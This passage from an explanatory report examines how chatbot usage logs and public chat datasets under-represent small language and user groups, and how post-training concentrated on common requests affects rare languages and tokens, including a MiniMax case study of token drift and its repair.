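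Logs can also undercount a language that people do use. Language-detection software often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters, as well as messages that mix languages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore recorded only whether a conversation was in the dominant language. A developer who relied on the software's detailed labels might conclude that the log contained little Hindi when much of the Hindi had been labeled as another language.

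The strongest evidence against a general pattern of people staying away is OpenAI's report that, by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But fast growth from a small base can leave a large gap. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, accounts for 21.6% of worldwide Claude use, according to Anthropic.

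### Counting messages, conversations or people

Even among people who use a chatbot, the weight each person gets depends on whether the developer counts messages, conversations or people. Suppose ten people each send 100 messages across five long conversations, and another 100 people send one message each. The first ten account for about 91% of the messages, 33% of the conversations and 9% of the people.

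| Unit counted | Ten heavy users | 100 light users | Heavy users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Conversations | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| People | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A training set drawn at random from messages would mostly reflect the ten, while one that took a single message from each person would mostly reflect the hundred. The sampling method also affects published statistics. For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and took one message from each. OpenAI drew messages directly for its later public data, and its *Download data and methodology* acknowledges that this changed some of the reported shares.

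Real use varies widely from person to person. In the four-country study, a quarter of participants had 15 conversations or fewer, half had 60 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. Given these figures and the total number of conversations, the least active quarter supplied at most about 2% of the conversations and the most active quarter at least 58%.

This matters more because heavy users want different things from everyone else, as Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Their study followed 11,905 people who used the English-language version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. The table compares the lightest and heaviest groups with light users in WildChat, the public dataset described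 earlier.

| Subject of conversation | Copilot users active 1–10 days | Copilot users active 26 days or more | WildChat users active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Heavy Copilot users asked more about programming and writing, while light users asked more about travel. Heavy users also seemed to get more done, as their completion rate for summaries was 19.3 points higher. Completion is a weak measure, because two people judging the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time, and "incomplete" often meant the user had no definite task.

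Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that light users of Copilot turn into heavy users as they learn, so heavy users' requests may not show what everyone will want later. People who became heavy users behaved differently from the start. Individuals changed their habits only slightly, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as those changes. Copilot's overall mix of requests did shift, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A year-old log may therefore come from a different population than the one the next model will serve.

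### Bias in public chat datasets

The public datasets that researchers use in place of company logs are also biased. WildChat's users came to it through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. As the last table shows, even its light users asked about programming more often than Copilot's heavy users did. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured how much WildChat's overall mix of subjects differed from each Copilot group's, on a scale where zero means identical. The difference was 0.28 for Copilot's light users and 0.19 for its heavy users. Later WildChat releases contain many automated prompts built from the same template, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out data from September 2024 onward.

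Another widely used dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from a website where people try out different models and, in a section called Chatbot Arena, vote to rank them. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined 600 of the conversations and found that 458 (76.3%) were in English. By comparison, they put English speakers at 25.9% of the world's internet users, citing the UN's International Telecommunication Union.

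That baseline appears to be several years old. Its figures for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian all match the 31 March 2020 table in Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020), while the chat dataset dates from 2023. Its figures for German and French differ from the table. Its 4.8% for Hindi would put Hindi fifth among languages online, but the table's top ten doesn't include it.

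Internet World Stats also assigns each person only one language. Someone who speaks Yoruba at home and writes English at work counts once, so the table doesn't measure how many people would like to use a chatbot in English. The 50-point gap between the dataset and the baseline is therefore imprecise, but it is hard to dismiss, because the dataset would be representative only if three quarters of internet users preferred English. Zahra and colleagues found one Arabic conversation, but would have found about 31 if Arabic had appeared in proportion to the baseline.

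Yan and colleagues' collection of publicly shared chats has a different imbalance:

| Language | LMSYS-Chat-1M sample | Publicly shared chats | Internet users, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 61.8% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 1.8% | under 3% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 1.7% | under 3% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | under 3% | 5.2% |
| Japanese | not reported | 18.0% | 2.6% |

Japanese's share of the chats in this dataset is about seven times its share of internet users. Yan and colleagues could only collect chats that someone had chosen to publish and that a web archive had saved, and people's sharing habits differ between countries. The figures for Chinese are low partly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people there use Chinese chatbots. Those chatbots may serve their users' needs well, but none of these datasets includes logs from them.

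The topics of the conversations are skewed as well. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains more conversations that test what models can do, while WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators. Combining several datasets would reduce these skews, but it wouldn't add people who are missing from all of them.

### When badly served users leave

A bias in the log can grow if a company keeps retraining on it. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this as a loop. Users who get poor results are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data, so the next model gives that group less weight and may serve it worse. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round, a fraction $\nu_k$ of them stay, and $b_k$ newcomers arrive, then in the next round it has

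$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}} = \nu_k \, \lambda_k + b_k$$

The group stops changing size when arrivals balance departures, which happens at

$$\lambda_k^{*} = \frac{b_k}{1-\nu_k}$$

Suppose two groups of users each gain 100 newcomers a month. From one month to the next, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second keep using the chatbot.

| Month | Well-served group | Badly served group | Badly served group's share |
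|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 6 | 469 | 238 | 34% |
| 12 | 718 | 249 | 26% |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |

The groups are equally interested in the product, but one ends up with a fifth of the users even before the model changes. Suppose the company then retrains on this log and the new model fits the larger group better, so that retention rises to 92% in that group and falls to 50% in the smaller one. The groups then settle at 1,250 and 200 users, and the smaller group's share falls to 14%.

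The loop can start even when both groups are the same size and equally well served. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the model outputs a single number. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and a user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. When the groups are equal in size, 0 minimises the average error. If chance raises the first group's share to 51%, the best output moves to −0.02, slightly more of that group stays, and its share in the next round is about 51.1%. At first, its lead grows by about a tenth each round, because retention in this example is very sensitive to error.

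Chatbots are less rigid than this. A model can answer one person in Welsh and another in English, so improving answers for one group need not make them worse for the other. If rare and common requests don't compete, the smaller group still supplies less data but doesn't necessarily get worse answers. The next section discusses how much they do compete.

There is little evidence that the loop operates in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on a program that suggests the next word as people type. They assigned paid workers to copy tweets written in either African-American English or standard American English and asked whether they would keep using the program. They used answers from 1,000 workers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. Nobody actually left a product, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they copied.

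In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that those who phrased their early requests in more varied ways tended to stay active longer. This is only a correlation, and people who intended to stay may have experimented more. The study didn't compare how well the chatbot had served those who stayed and those who left. Zhu and colleagues also found that users began to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that a visibly new model can prompt people to try things again.

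Newcomers can also hide the loop. If the badly served group in the example above gained 400 newcomers a month, it would settle at 1,000 users, as many as the well-served group, while still losing 40% of its users every month. Chatterji and colleagues found that adoption is growing fast in lower-income countries, but this could happen even if users there are poorly served. To find out, a company would have to compare retention between groups.

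### How privacy rules hide small groups

A company's own privacy rules often limit what it can learn about how a small group of users is faring. Anthropic's Clio clusters similar conversations, then has to discard any cluster below a minimum number of accounts or conversations, because describing a very small cluster can expose the people in it. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

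The Economic Index also has minimums. A country needs at least 200 conversations to be included and a US state at least 100, according to data notes copied on Baselight, a site that hosts datasets. Anthropic recently analysed 250,000 conversations for each of two outside research teams. If the country minimum applied to a sample of that size, any group with less than 0.08% of the conversations would be left out of the results.

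The loss is greater when an analyst combines two characteristics. Suppose a language accounts for 2,500 of those 250,000 conversations (1%), and its speakers' requests are spread evenly over 50 tasks. Each task then has only 50 conversations in that language. The analyst can see that people use the language but not which tasks they ask for help with. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) confirms that the company suppresses small overlaps between groups as well as small groups. The company also plans to raise its minimums "substantially", after outside testers linked one group of conversations to a particular open-source project.

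OpenAI (2026) also sets minimum group sizes for its public statistics and adds random noise to the numbers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) omits countries with too little data. Noise of around 20 messages hardly affects a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 30 nearly meaningless.

Published usage data leaves out some people for reasons unrelated to the size of their group. OpenAI's statistics exclude users who opted out of training, those who gave an age under 18, and everyone on a business plan. Anthropic also left business customers out of its outside research. A tax lawyer or a radiologist whose employer pays for the chatbot may therefore be missing from the published data on what people need. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures probably understate business and technical use.

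These rules apply to statistics, and a conversation too unusual to appear in a report may still be in the training data. The rules mainly affect whether staff and outside researchers notice a problem. Analysing more conversations is a fairly cheap way to see smaller groups without lowering the minimum. With a minimum of 200, a sample of ten million would reveal groups as small as 0.002% of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so ten million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. A larger sample still wouldn't reveal a community with fewer members than the minimum number of accounts.

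### What A/B tests can't detect

An A/B test could in principle reveal that a new model serves some group worse, but small groups produce too few reactions. Suppose users react to 0.1% of answers, about the rate of "Love" reactions at Meta, and a group sends 10,000 prompts to each version. The company should expect about ten reactions per version. If the true rate is $p$ and each version receives $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

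$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0009$$

or 0.09 percentage points. If the new model halved the group's reaction rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the change would be 0.05 points, well within the margin. The company would see something like ten reactions to the old version and five to the new one, which could easily be chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the company would need about 47,000 prompts from the group for each version. If the group sends one in every thousand prompts, each version would need about 47 million prompts in total. The true requirement is higher, because the company learns less from several prompts by one person than from the same number by different people. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A company that compared 100 languages at the usual 95% standard would expect about five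 even if nothing had changed, and a stricter standard would require still more data.

Grading answers directly takes far less data. If the old model answers 60% of a group's requests acceptably and the new one only 40%, grading 100 answers from each would give the company roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The company would need someone who knows the group's language or specialist field to choose the requests and judge the answers. It could also include requests from people who have stopped using the chatbot or never started.

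## Do rare requests gain or lose when training concentrates on common ones?

Rare requests usually gain when training concentrates on common ones, but less than they would from examples of their own, and abilities missing from the training data can get worse. The gains come from transfer, in which training on one kind of request improves performance on another. For example, a model that learns from English examples to answer a question and then stop will often do the same in Finnish.

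Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its error on the current examples. Write $g_c$ for the gradient on common requests (the direction in which their error rises fastest), $g_r$ for the gradient on rare requests, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A small step on common requests then changes the error on rare requests by about

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \,(g_c \cdot g_r)$$

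If common and rare requests need similar adjustments, the product in brackets is positive and the error on rare requests falls too. If they need opposite adjustments, the error on rare requests rises, an effect researchers call interference.

A rare request can also improve and still lose out, because a developer with a fixed number of training examples could have spent some of them on it. A simple ratio captures this:

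$$\tau_k = \frac{\text{gain on } k \text{ from training on common requests}}{\text{gain on } k \text{ from the same amount of training on } k}$$

If $\tau_k$ is 1, requests of kind $k$ lose nothing when the developer ignores them. If it is between 0 and 1, performance on them improves, but by less than it could have. If it is negative, performance on them gets worse. Most of the evidence concerns languages, because researchers can translate one task into many languages and compare the results. Much less evidence covers rare subjects and unusual tasks.

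### Early evidence for transfer

InstructGPT gave an early sign of transfer. Its post-training data was almost all in English and contained little code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could summarise code and answer questions about it. They supported this with selected examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, measured transfer between languages in SFT. They translated 4,640 English requests and answers into 11 other languages and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on different mixtures. For each language, they also trained a reference model on that language alone. Another model compared the answers from each mixture with those from the reference model, and a score of 50 meant that the two did equally well.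 Training on a single foreign language gave lower scores, but even the model trained on Hindi, the weakest source, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

Replacing 40 English examples, fewer than four for each added language, substantially raised scores in those languages. In a similar test with five added languages, scores also rose in six languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data. When Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed number of examples among three or four languages, the average score in the absent languages came close to 50. Leaving those languages out barely lowered their scores, so $\tau_k$ was near 1.

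The experiment's conditions favoured transfer. PaLM 2 was pretrained on hundreds of languages, and all 12 in the experiment were among the 50 most common in its pretraining data. The test requests were translated from English, so none reflected needs specific to speakers of Swahili or Estonian.

Other early work found similar transfer in models with less multilingual pretraining. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) reports that four models pretrained mostly on English needed two or three fine-tuning languages for effective transfer, with significant gains in languages that have a large or medium amount of digital text. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, found that even English-only fine-tuning could work if the dataset was large enough and the training settings were chosen with other languages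 in mind. The main weakness was low factual accuracy outside English, which suggests that the ability to respond to requests transferred better than factual knowledge.

### Sharing a fixed budget

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving training examples to rare requests makes a model worse at common ones. It studied preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people would prefer. Each run used about 50,000 prompts, but the number of languages they covered varied. The starting model, Aya 23, had already gone through SFT in 23 languages.

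They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a stored set of better and worse answers, with RL, which uses new answers that the model writes during training. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Languages sharing 50,000 prompts | Prompts in English | English, DPO | English, RL | Average of 23 languages, DPO | Average of 23 languages, RL |
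|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Five | 10,000 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| All 23 | about 2,200 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 |

English-only training helped other languages a little. With RL, the model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 39.3% in the 22 languages it had not trained on. Training on five languages helped much more, with 54.9% wins and 35.5% losses in the 18 languages left out of training.

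Sharing the prompts with other languages did not always hurt English. With RL, English did better when it shared them with four or even 22 other languages. With DPO, its win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when all 23 languages shared the prompts, as competition for a fixed budget would produce. But the English test had only 200 prompts, so the drop amounts to 15 answers and could be partly chance. The averages across 23 languages are more reliable because they rest on far more answers.

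### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

In the broadest recent test, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on automatically generated mathematics and logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once more on an equal mix of all 11. Every run had the same number of steps, and the puzzles became harder as the model improved, so models did not start with impossible tasks in their weaker languages.

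The next table gives the average gain in percentage points on new puzzles of the same types. The last column is $\tau_k$ for English-only training.

| Test language | Trained on English only | Trained on the test language only | Trained on the equal mix | Transfer ratio for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 23.2 | 85% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 24.0 | 74% |
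| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 22.6 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 | 54% |

English-only training improved performance in every language. French speakers got most of the improvement that training in their own language would have brought, but Swahili speakers got only about half. Training in English therefore transferred least well to Swahili, which already had little training text.

Switching from English-only training to the equal mix cut the gain in English from 25.9 to 23.8 points and raised the gain in Swahili by 3.4 points. These changes are similar in size, so whether the mix is better depends on how a developer weights the languages. If 95% of requests were in English and 5% in Swahili, the mix would lower the frequency-weighted average by about 1.8 points.

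Transfer between languages was more complete on types of puzzle that the models had never practised. On these, English-only training raised Swahili scores by 5.9 points, 80% of the 7.4-point gain from Swahili-only training. In French, the gains from English-only and French-only training were almost the same. This suggests that practice in the test language helped most with familiar tasks, and that general problem-solving skill transferred more easily between languages.

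Results may be worse for ordinary chatbot requests than these figures suggest. Dobler and colleagues rewarded the models for reasoning in English whatever the language of the question, so a model could understand a Swahili puzzle, work in English and give a short answer. A model asked to write a letter in Swahili can't avoid its weak Swahili this way. In separate runs that rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, average scores in the training language were 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model, with larger losses in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in languages such as French.

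#### Is the most common language the best teacher?

English is the most common language in many training sets, but training on it doesn't always transfer best to other languages. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained with RL on German problems averaged 71.5% across languages, while one trained on English problems averaged 62.7%. In Bengali, the German-trained model scored 63.3% and the English-trained one 47.5%.

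Dobler and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they averaged over nine models. German training raised Swahili scores by 19.4 points, only 2.1 more than English training did. They note that the earlier experiment covered two base models, so its large gap may have depended on the choice of models. The source language probably matters less than the 2025 result suggests, but neither experiment supports assuming that English is best because it is most frequent.

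Common-language data can also make training on a rarer language more stable. In *IRIS* (2026), a study of mathematics in Hindi and Marathi, RL on Hindi alone lowered the average reward from about 2.5 to 2.0 within 250 steps. When the researchers added English problems, the reward rose steadily. They suggest that the English examples preserved the model's reasoning while the Hindi ones taught it to express that reasoning. However, reward during training is weaker evidence than a score on new questions. Dobler and colleagues also trained successfully on single languages after adjusting the difficulty of the puzzles. Still, a developer who replaced all common requests with rare ones could serve the rare ones worse.

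### What does not carry over

Skills such as following instructions and checking a calculation apply in many languages, but a model has to learn the vocabulary of Luxembourgish or the syntax of a little-used programming language from text that contains it.

*Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses Luxembourgish as a favourable test of cross-lingual transfer, because the language is closely related to German, uses the same alphabet and has a fairly strong presence online. Transfer alone still left substantial weaknesses, and Luxembourgish data alone was rarely enough because there is too little of it. Combining the two worked best. Languages that are less like the major ones, or have less text online, will probably benefit less from transfer.

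In one experiment, post-training on common requests helped models write in rare programming languages, but only after pretraining had supplied knowledge of the language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) continued pretraining base models on rarely used languages such as Gleam. It then took the difference between a released assistant and its base model, which represents what post-training had added, and applied it to the models trained on the rare languages. This raised the rate at which their programs passed tests by 12% on average and by up to 33%, without new instruction examples in the rare language.

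Filling a gap with poor data can also do harm. Many teams translate English training answers into languages for which they have none, and the model may then copy the translations' unnatural phrasing. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) instead proposes RL on the model's own answers, so the model never has to imitate a translation and can keep the fluency it learned in pretraining. This depends on the base model already being fluent, so it cannot make up for missing pretraining text.

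### When common training damages rare abilities

So far, training concentrated on common requests has mostly made models better at rare ones too, but by less than it could have. In other experiments, models handled rare requests worse than before. RL lowered even InstructGPT's scores on several public tests below those of its base model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into RL, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

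Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, studied when fine-tuning on some languages damages others. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on translation between English and Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, then tested translation involving Indonesian, which the fine-tuning had left out. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, little changed. With 120,000, translation into Indonesian began to worsen, and with 1.2 million the losses were severe. Larger models lost less. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed, offered no clear protection.

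They also describe how the mix of training examples can teach a model a false rule. If German appears only in sentences to be translated into English, the model may learn that German text always calls for an English translation. A later request to translate German into Czech then conflicts with that rule, even though the model has been trained on both languages.

Clear instructions made such damage less likely. When Liu and Niehues stated the target language in words, fine-tuning a small Qwen model raised its English-to-Indonesian quality score from 71.6 to 80.9, although the training data contained no Indonesian. When they used short language codes with the same training sentences, the score rose only to 72.1, and the average over four directions into Indonesian fell below its level before fine-tuning.

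The breadth of the training data also matters. Harmon and colleagues found consistently high forgetting in models trained narrowly on programming problems, and low to moderate forgetting in a family of models trained on a wider mix. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the test's format. For example, a programming model might answer a multiple-choice question inside computer code, where the scoring program could not find the answer.

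#### Success can become a source of imbalance

Developers often train only on answers that succeeded, which can concentrate training on whatever the model already does well, even if users' requests are balanced. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models handled simulated customer-service requests each day and trained each night on their successful conversations. Retail had more than twice as many practice tasks as air travel, but about three quarters of the training examples came from air travel because the models succeeded there more often.

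| Subject | Practised? | Success on day 0 | Success on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Yes, most of the lessons | 28% | 35% |
| Retail | Yes, fewer lessons | 11% | 6% |
| Telecoms | No | 32% | 10% |

These are averages for the larger of two models, which had 1.7 billion parameters. All the lessons were correct, so bad examples cannot explain the fall in telecoms. But the experiment had only three runs, and Kongsilp treats changes below about 10 points as noise, so the telecoms result is the only clear change. The experiment also didn't include a comparison model that kept working without nightly training. It is a warning about selecting examples by success, as Meta did when it kept only answers above a score threshold, but it isn't strong evidence about large chatbots.

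#### Damage in the opposite direction

Training on rare requests can also worsen performance on common ones. When Dobler and colleagues trained already post-trained Qwen3 models only on Swahili or only on Telugu, the models' scores fell sharply on unfamiliar puzzles with English content, while their performance in the training language held up. On difficult mathematics, however, the 4-billion-parameter version's average score fell by 15.7 points in the training language and by 20.7 points in other languages.

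Including only English prompts mostly prevented the losses in difficult mathematics, while an equal mix of 11 languages was less effective. Some abilities seem to depend on continued training in English, at least in these models. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty might have limited the damage. Their results suggest that the danger comes from dropping any kind of request altogether.

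### Why a MiniMax model could not write "Ma Jiaqi"

In a 2026 investigation, the Chinese developer MiniMax traced this kind of damage to a particular part of a model. Users had noticed that its M2 chatbot seemed unable to write the name of Ma Jiaqi, the leader of the Chinese boy band Teens in Times. It could still give basic facts about the singer, such as his group and debut date.

"Jiaqi" is one of the 200,064 tokens in the M2 models' vocabulary. Its input vector, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input, was of normal size and close to the vectors for the names of other Chinese celebrities, which suggests that the model had learned the token well. MiniMax had first suspected that the model never properly learned it because pretraining had split the name into two tokens.

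MiniMax then gave the base model and the post-trained model the same prompt, with two answered questions about members of other bands followed by a question about who leads Teens in Times. The base model wrote "Ma Jiaqi" and the post-trained model did not, so the model had lost the ability to produce the name during post-training. When MiniMax searched its post-training data, it found fewer than five samples that contained the token.

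#### Why comprehension survived

The model uses different vectors for reading and writing. When it writes, its output layer compares a vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ with the model's current internal state $h$. The probability of choosing token $v$ is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}}$$

At each position in an SFT example, one token is the correct next one. In the simplest form of training, every output vector then changes by

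$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(y_v - p_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves toward $h$, which makes the model more likely to choose it in a similar situation. Every other token's vector moves slightly away. Suppose the example answers contain 100 million tokens and "Jiaqi" is correct four times. Its output vector gets four pulls toward the right situations and nearly 100 million very small pushes away from others.

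The input vector for "Jiaqi" gets no such pushes, because training adjusts it only when the token appears in the text the model reads. A rare token's input vector therefore stays almost where pretraining left it. MiniMax found that the input vectors had barely changed during SFT, but the output vector for "Jiaqi" was among those that had changed most. Its nearest neighbours in the output layer were mostly Chinese names after pretraining, but after SFT they included many tool-use markers and other unrelated fragments.

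So the model could understand a question and still choose the wrong token for the answer. When asked to repeat the Chinese phrase for "painless abortion" three times, it wrote only "abortion". When the right word in Japanese was "amazing", it wrote "cute".

#### The same problem in Japanese

MiniMax next looked for other tokens whose output vectors had changed a lot. More than 40% of the most affected tokens were Japanese expressions, many of them typical of blogs and commercial websites. The company measured the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 if a vector points in the same direction as before and falls as the direction changes. It counted tokens below 0.95, whose vectors had turned by more than about 18 degrees.

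| Language or script | Tokens in the vocabulary | Share that drifted past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8,787 | 29.7% |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 4.4% |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 3.9% |
| Russian | 3,928 | 3.7% |
| English and other Latin script | 133,798 | 3.5% |
| Korean | 3,919 | 3.3% |

This also offered an explanation for users' reports that M2.5, a model in the same series, sometimes inserted words from other languages into Japanese conversations. MiniMax concluded that its post-training data had covered too little Japanese vocabulary, so Japanese tokens drifted and became easier to confuse with others.

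Japanese has a lot of digital text and, judging by the publicly shared chats described earlier, many chatbot users. Evidently, a language can be common among users in general and still be too rare in one company's post-training data.

#### The repair

MiniMax divided its model's whole vocabulary into random groups of about 8,000 tokens. It turned each shuffled group into a conversation in which the user asked the model to repeat the list and the model did. Across about 500 of these conversations, every token appeared at least 20 times in the responses the model was trained to produce. The company then ran SFT with and without them.

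With the added conversations, no token drifted past the threshold, and the model could name the leader of Teens in Times. The table gives the results of the other tests, with 100 answers to each language prompt.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | SFT with repetition conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Russian characters in answers to a Japanese question about New Year's gifts of money | 47% | 1% |
| Russian characters in answers to a Japanese question about a shrine on Mount Fuji | 5% | 1% |
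| Chinese characters in Korean short stories | 49% | 38% |
| Individual problem cases answered correctly | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The fall from 47% to 1% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single question. The change on the Mount Fuji question is small enough to be chance. The Korean result is unclear, because MiniMax reports the rate without the repair as 49% in its table but 30% in its text. If the text is right, the repair did not help in Korean. Korean tokens had drifted less than tokens in any other language in the table, so drift is unlikely to be the main reason for the Chinese characters. MiniMax suspects some of its training samples mixed the two languages.

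The failure with Ma Jiaqi's name was also partial. In the company's own comparison, the unrepaired model wrote a correct introduction to the singer when the request included his name, but failed when it had to produce the name itself.

The evidence in this case comes entirely from MiniMax's account of its own models and a small number of tests. MiniMax does not say that its training mix came from usage logs, so the case is not direct evidence that frequency weighting causes harm. It does show how such harm could arise, because many tokens would also appear rarely or never in data that follows common requests.

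The repair took only roughly eight million tokens of artificial text, because each word had to appear only a small number of times. But repeating a list of words doesn't teach a model anything about Japanese inheritance law or how to write a polite complaint. This method can protect the words needed for rare requests, but the skills still require real examples or transfer.

### Separating weak pretraining from harmful post-training

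MiniMax could identify post-training as the cause because it also tested the base model. Other developers can make the same comparison for any rare need. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each of the four outcomes that Harmon and colleagues distinguish.

| Base model | Post-trained model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pretraining supplied the ability and post-training kept it |
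| Right | Wrong | Post-training damaged the ability or made it harder to use |
| Wrong | Right | Post-training brought out the ability or taught it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Pretraining supplied too little, or neither test brought the ability out |

If most failures in Quechua fell into the second row, changing the post-training data would be a sensible remedy. If most fell into the last row, the developer would probably need more Quechua text in pretraining. The comparison requires access to the base model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial chatbots.

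The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a base model may have an ability that appears only with a carefully built prompt. Harmon and colleagues gave base models several worked examples to teach them the format. Another check is to train the model briefly on the rare need. If a small amount of data improves performance a lot, the model probably had much of the ability already.

In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Alibaba's released model Qwen3-32B on about 2,300 school mathematics problems in Swahili. Its score rose from 32.0% to 68.8%. That number of problems could hardly have taught a model both Swahili and arithmetic, so Alibaba's own training had probably left some ability unused.

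However, part of the rise may have come from the scoring, which counted a correct number as wrong if the model put extra characters around it. Under this rule GPT-4o scored 68.0%, while it scored 78.8% in an earlier test with prompts chosen to suit each model. Before training, Qwen3-32B had also scored below much smaller versions of the same model, which would be odd if the test measured only knowledge. The same method raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score only from 52.8% to 53.6%.

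#### Guesses and accidents of training

Some answers change from right to wrong even though the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 40 four-option questions it doesn't know. It will get about ten right, and if it guesses again after post-training, it will get seven or eight of those ten wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these lucky answers before they report forgetting.

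Training also has a random element, since developers shuffle the examples and start some of the model's weights at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in these random choices. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the test required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. A developer who saw only that run might have concluded that training had damaged the model's Greek, when at least part of the problem was that the model followed the required format less often.

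Testing after every stage of training helps locate a real loss. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines an unusual request, asking a model to choose among options at random with given probabilities. Post-trained models from three families did worse than their base models. In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the error grew with each stage of post-training. When a base model received further pretraining on non-instruction data instead, its error fell slightly, from 0.203 to 0.168 (0 is a perfect match), so more training in general was not the cause.

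Even if frequency weighting seemed to cause a clear loss during post-training, the wording of the examples, the reward or the length of training could also be responsible. To test the weighting, a developer would have to post-train the same base model on two sets of examples that differ only in their mix of requests, and repeat each run several times. Reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs for each mix if results varied between runs as much as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found.

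## How well do current models serve speakers of minority languages?

The best current models answer translated exam questions almost as well in Yoruba or Swahili as in English, and the gap has narrowed quickly. Smaller models lag further behind. The exams leave out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and don't test whether a model writes well in the ones they include. Models also answer some practical questions worse in Spanish than in English, even though Spanish has a great deal of digital text.

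### Scores on a translated exam

Laboratories often measure the language gap with translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large multiple-choice exam originally written in English. One version, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for four current Claude models in 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

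| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
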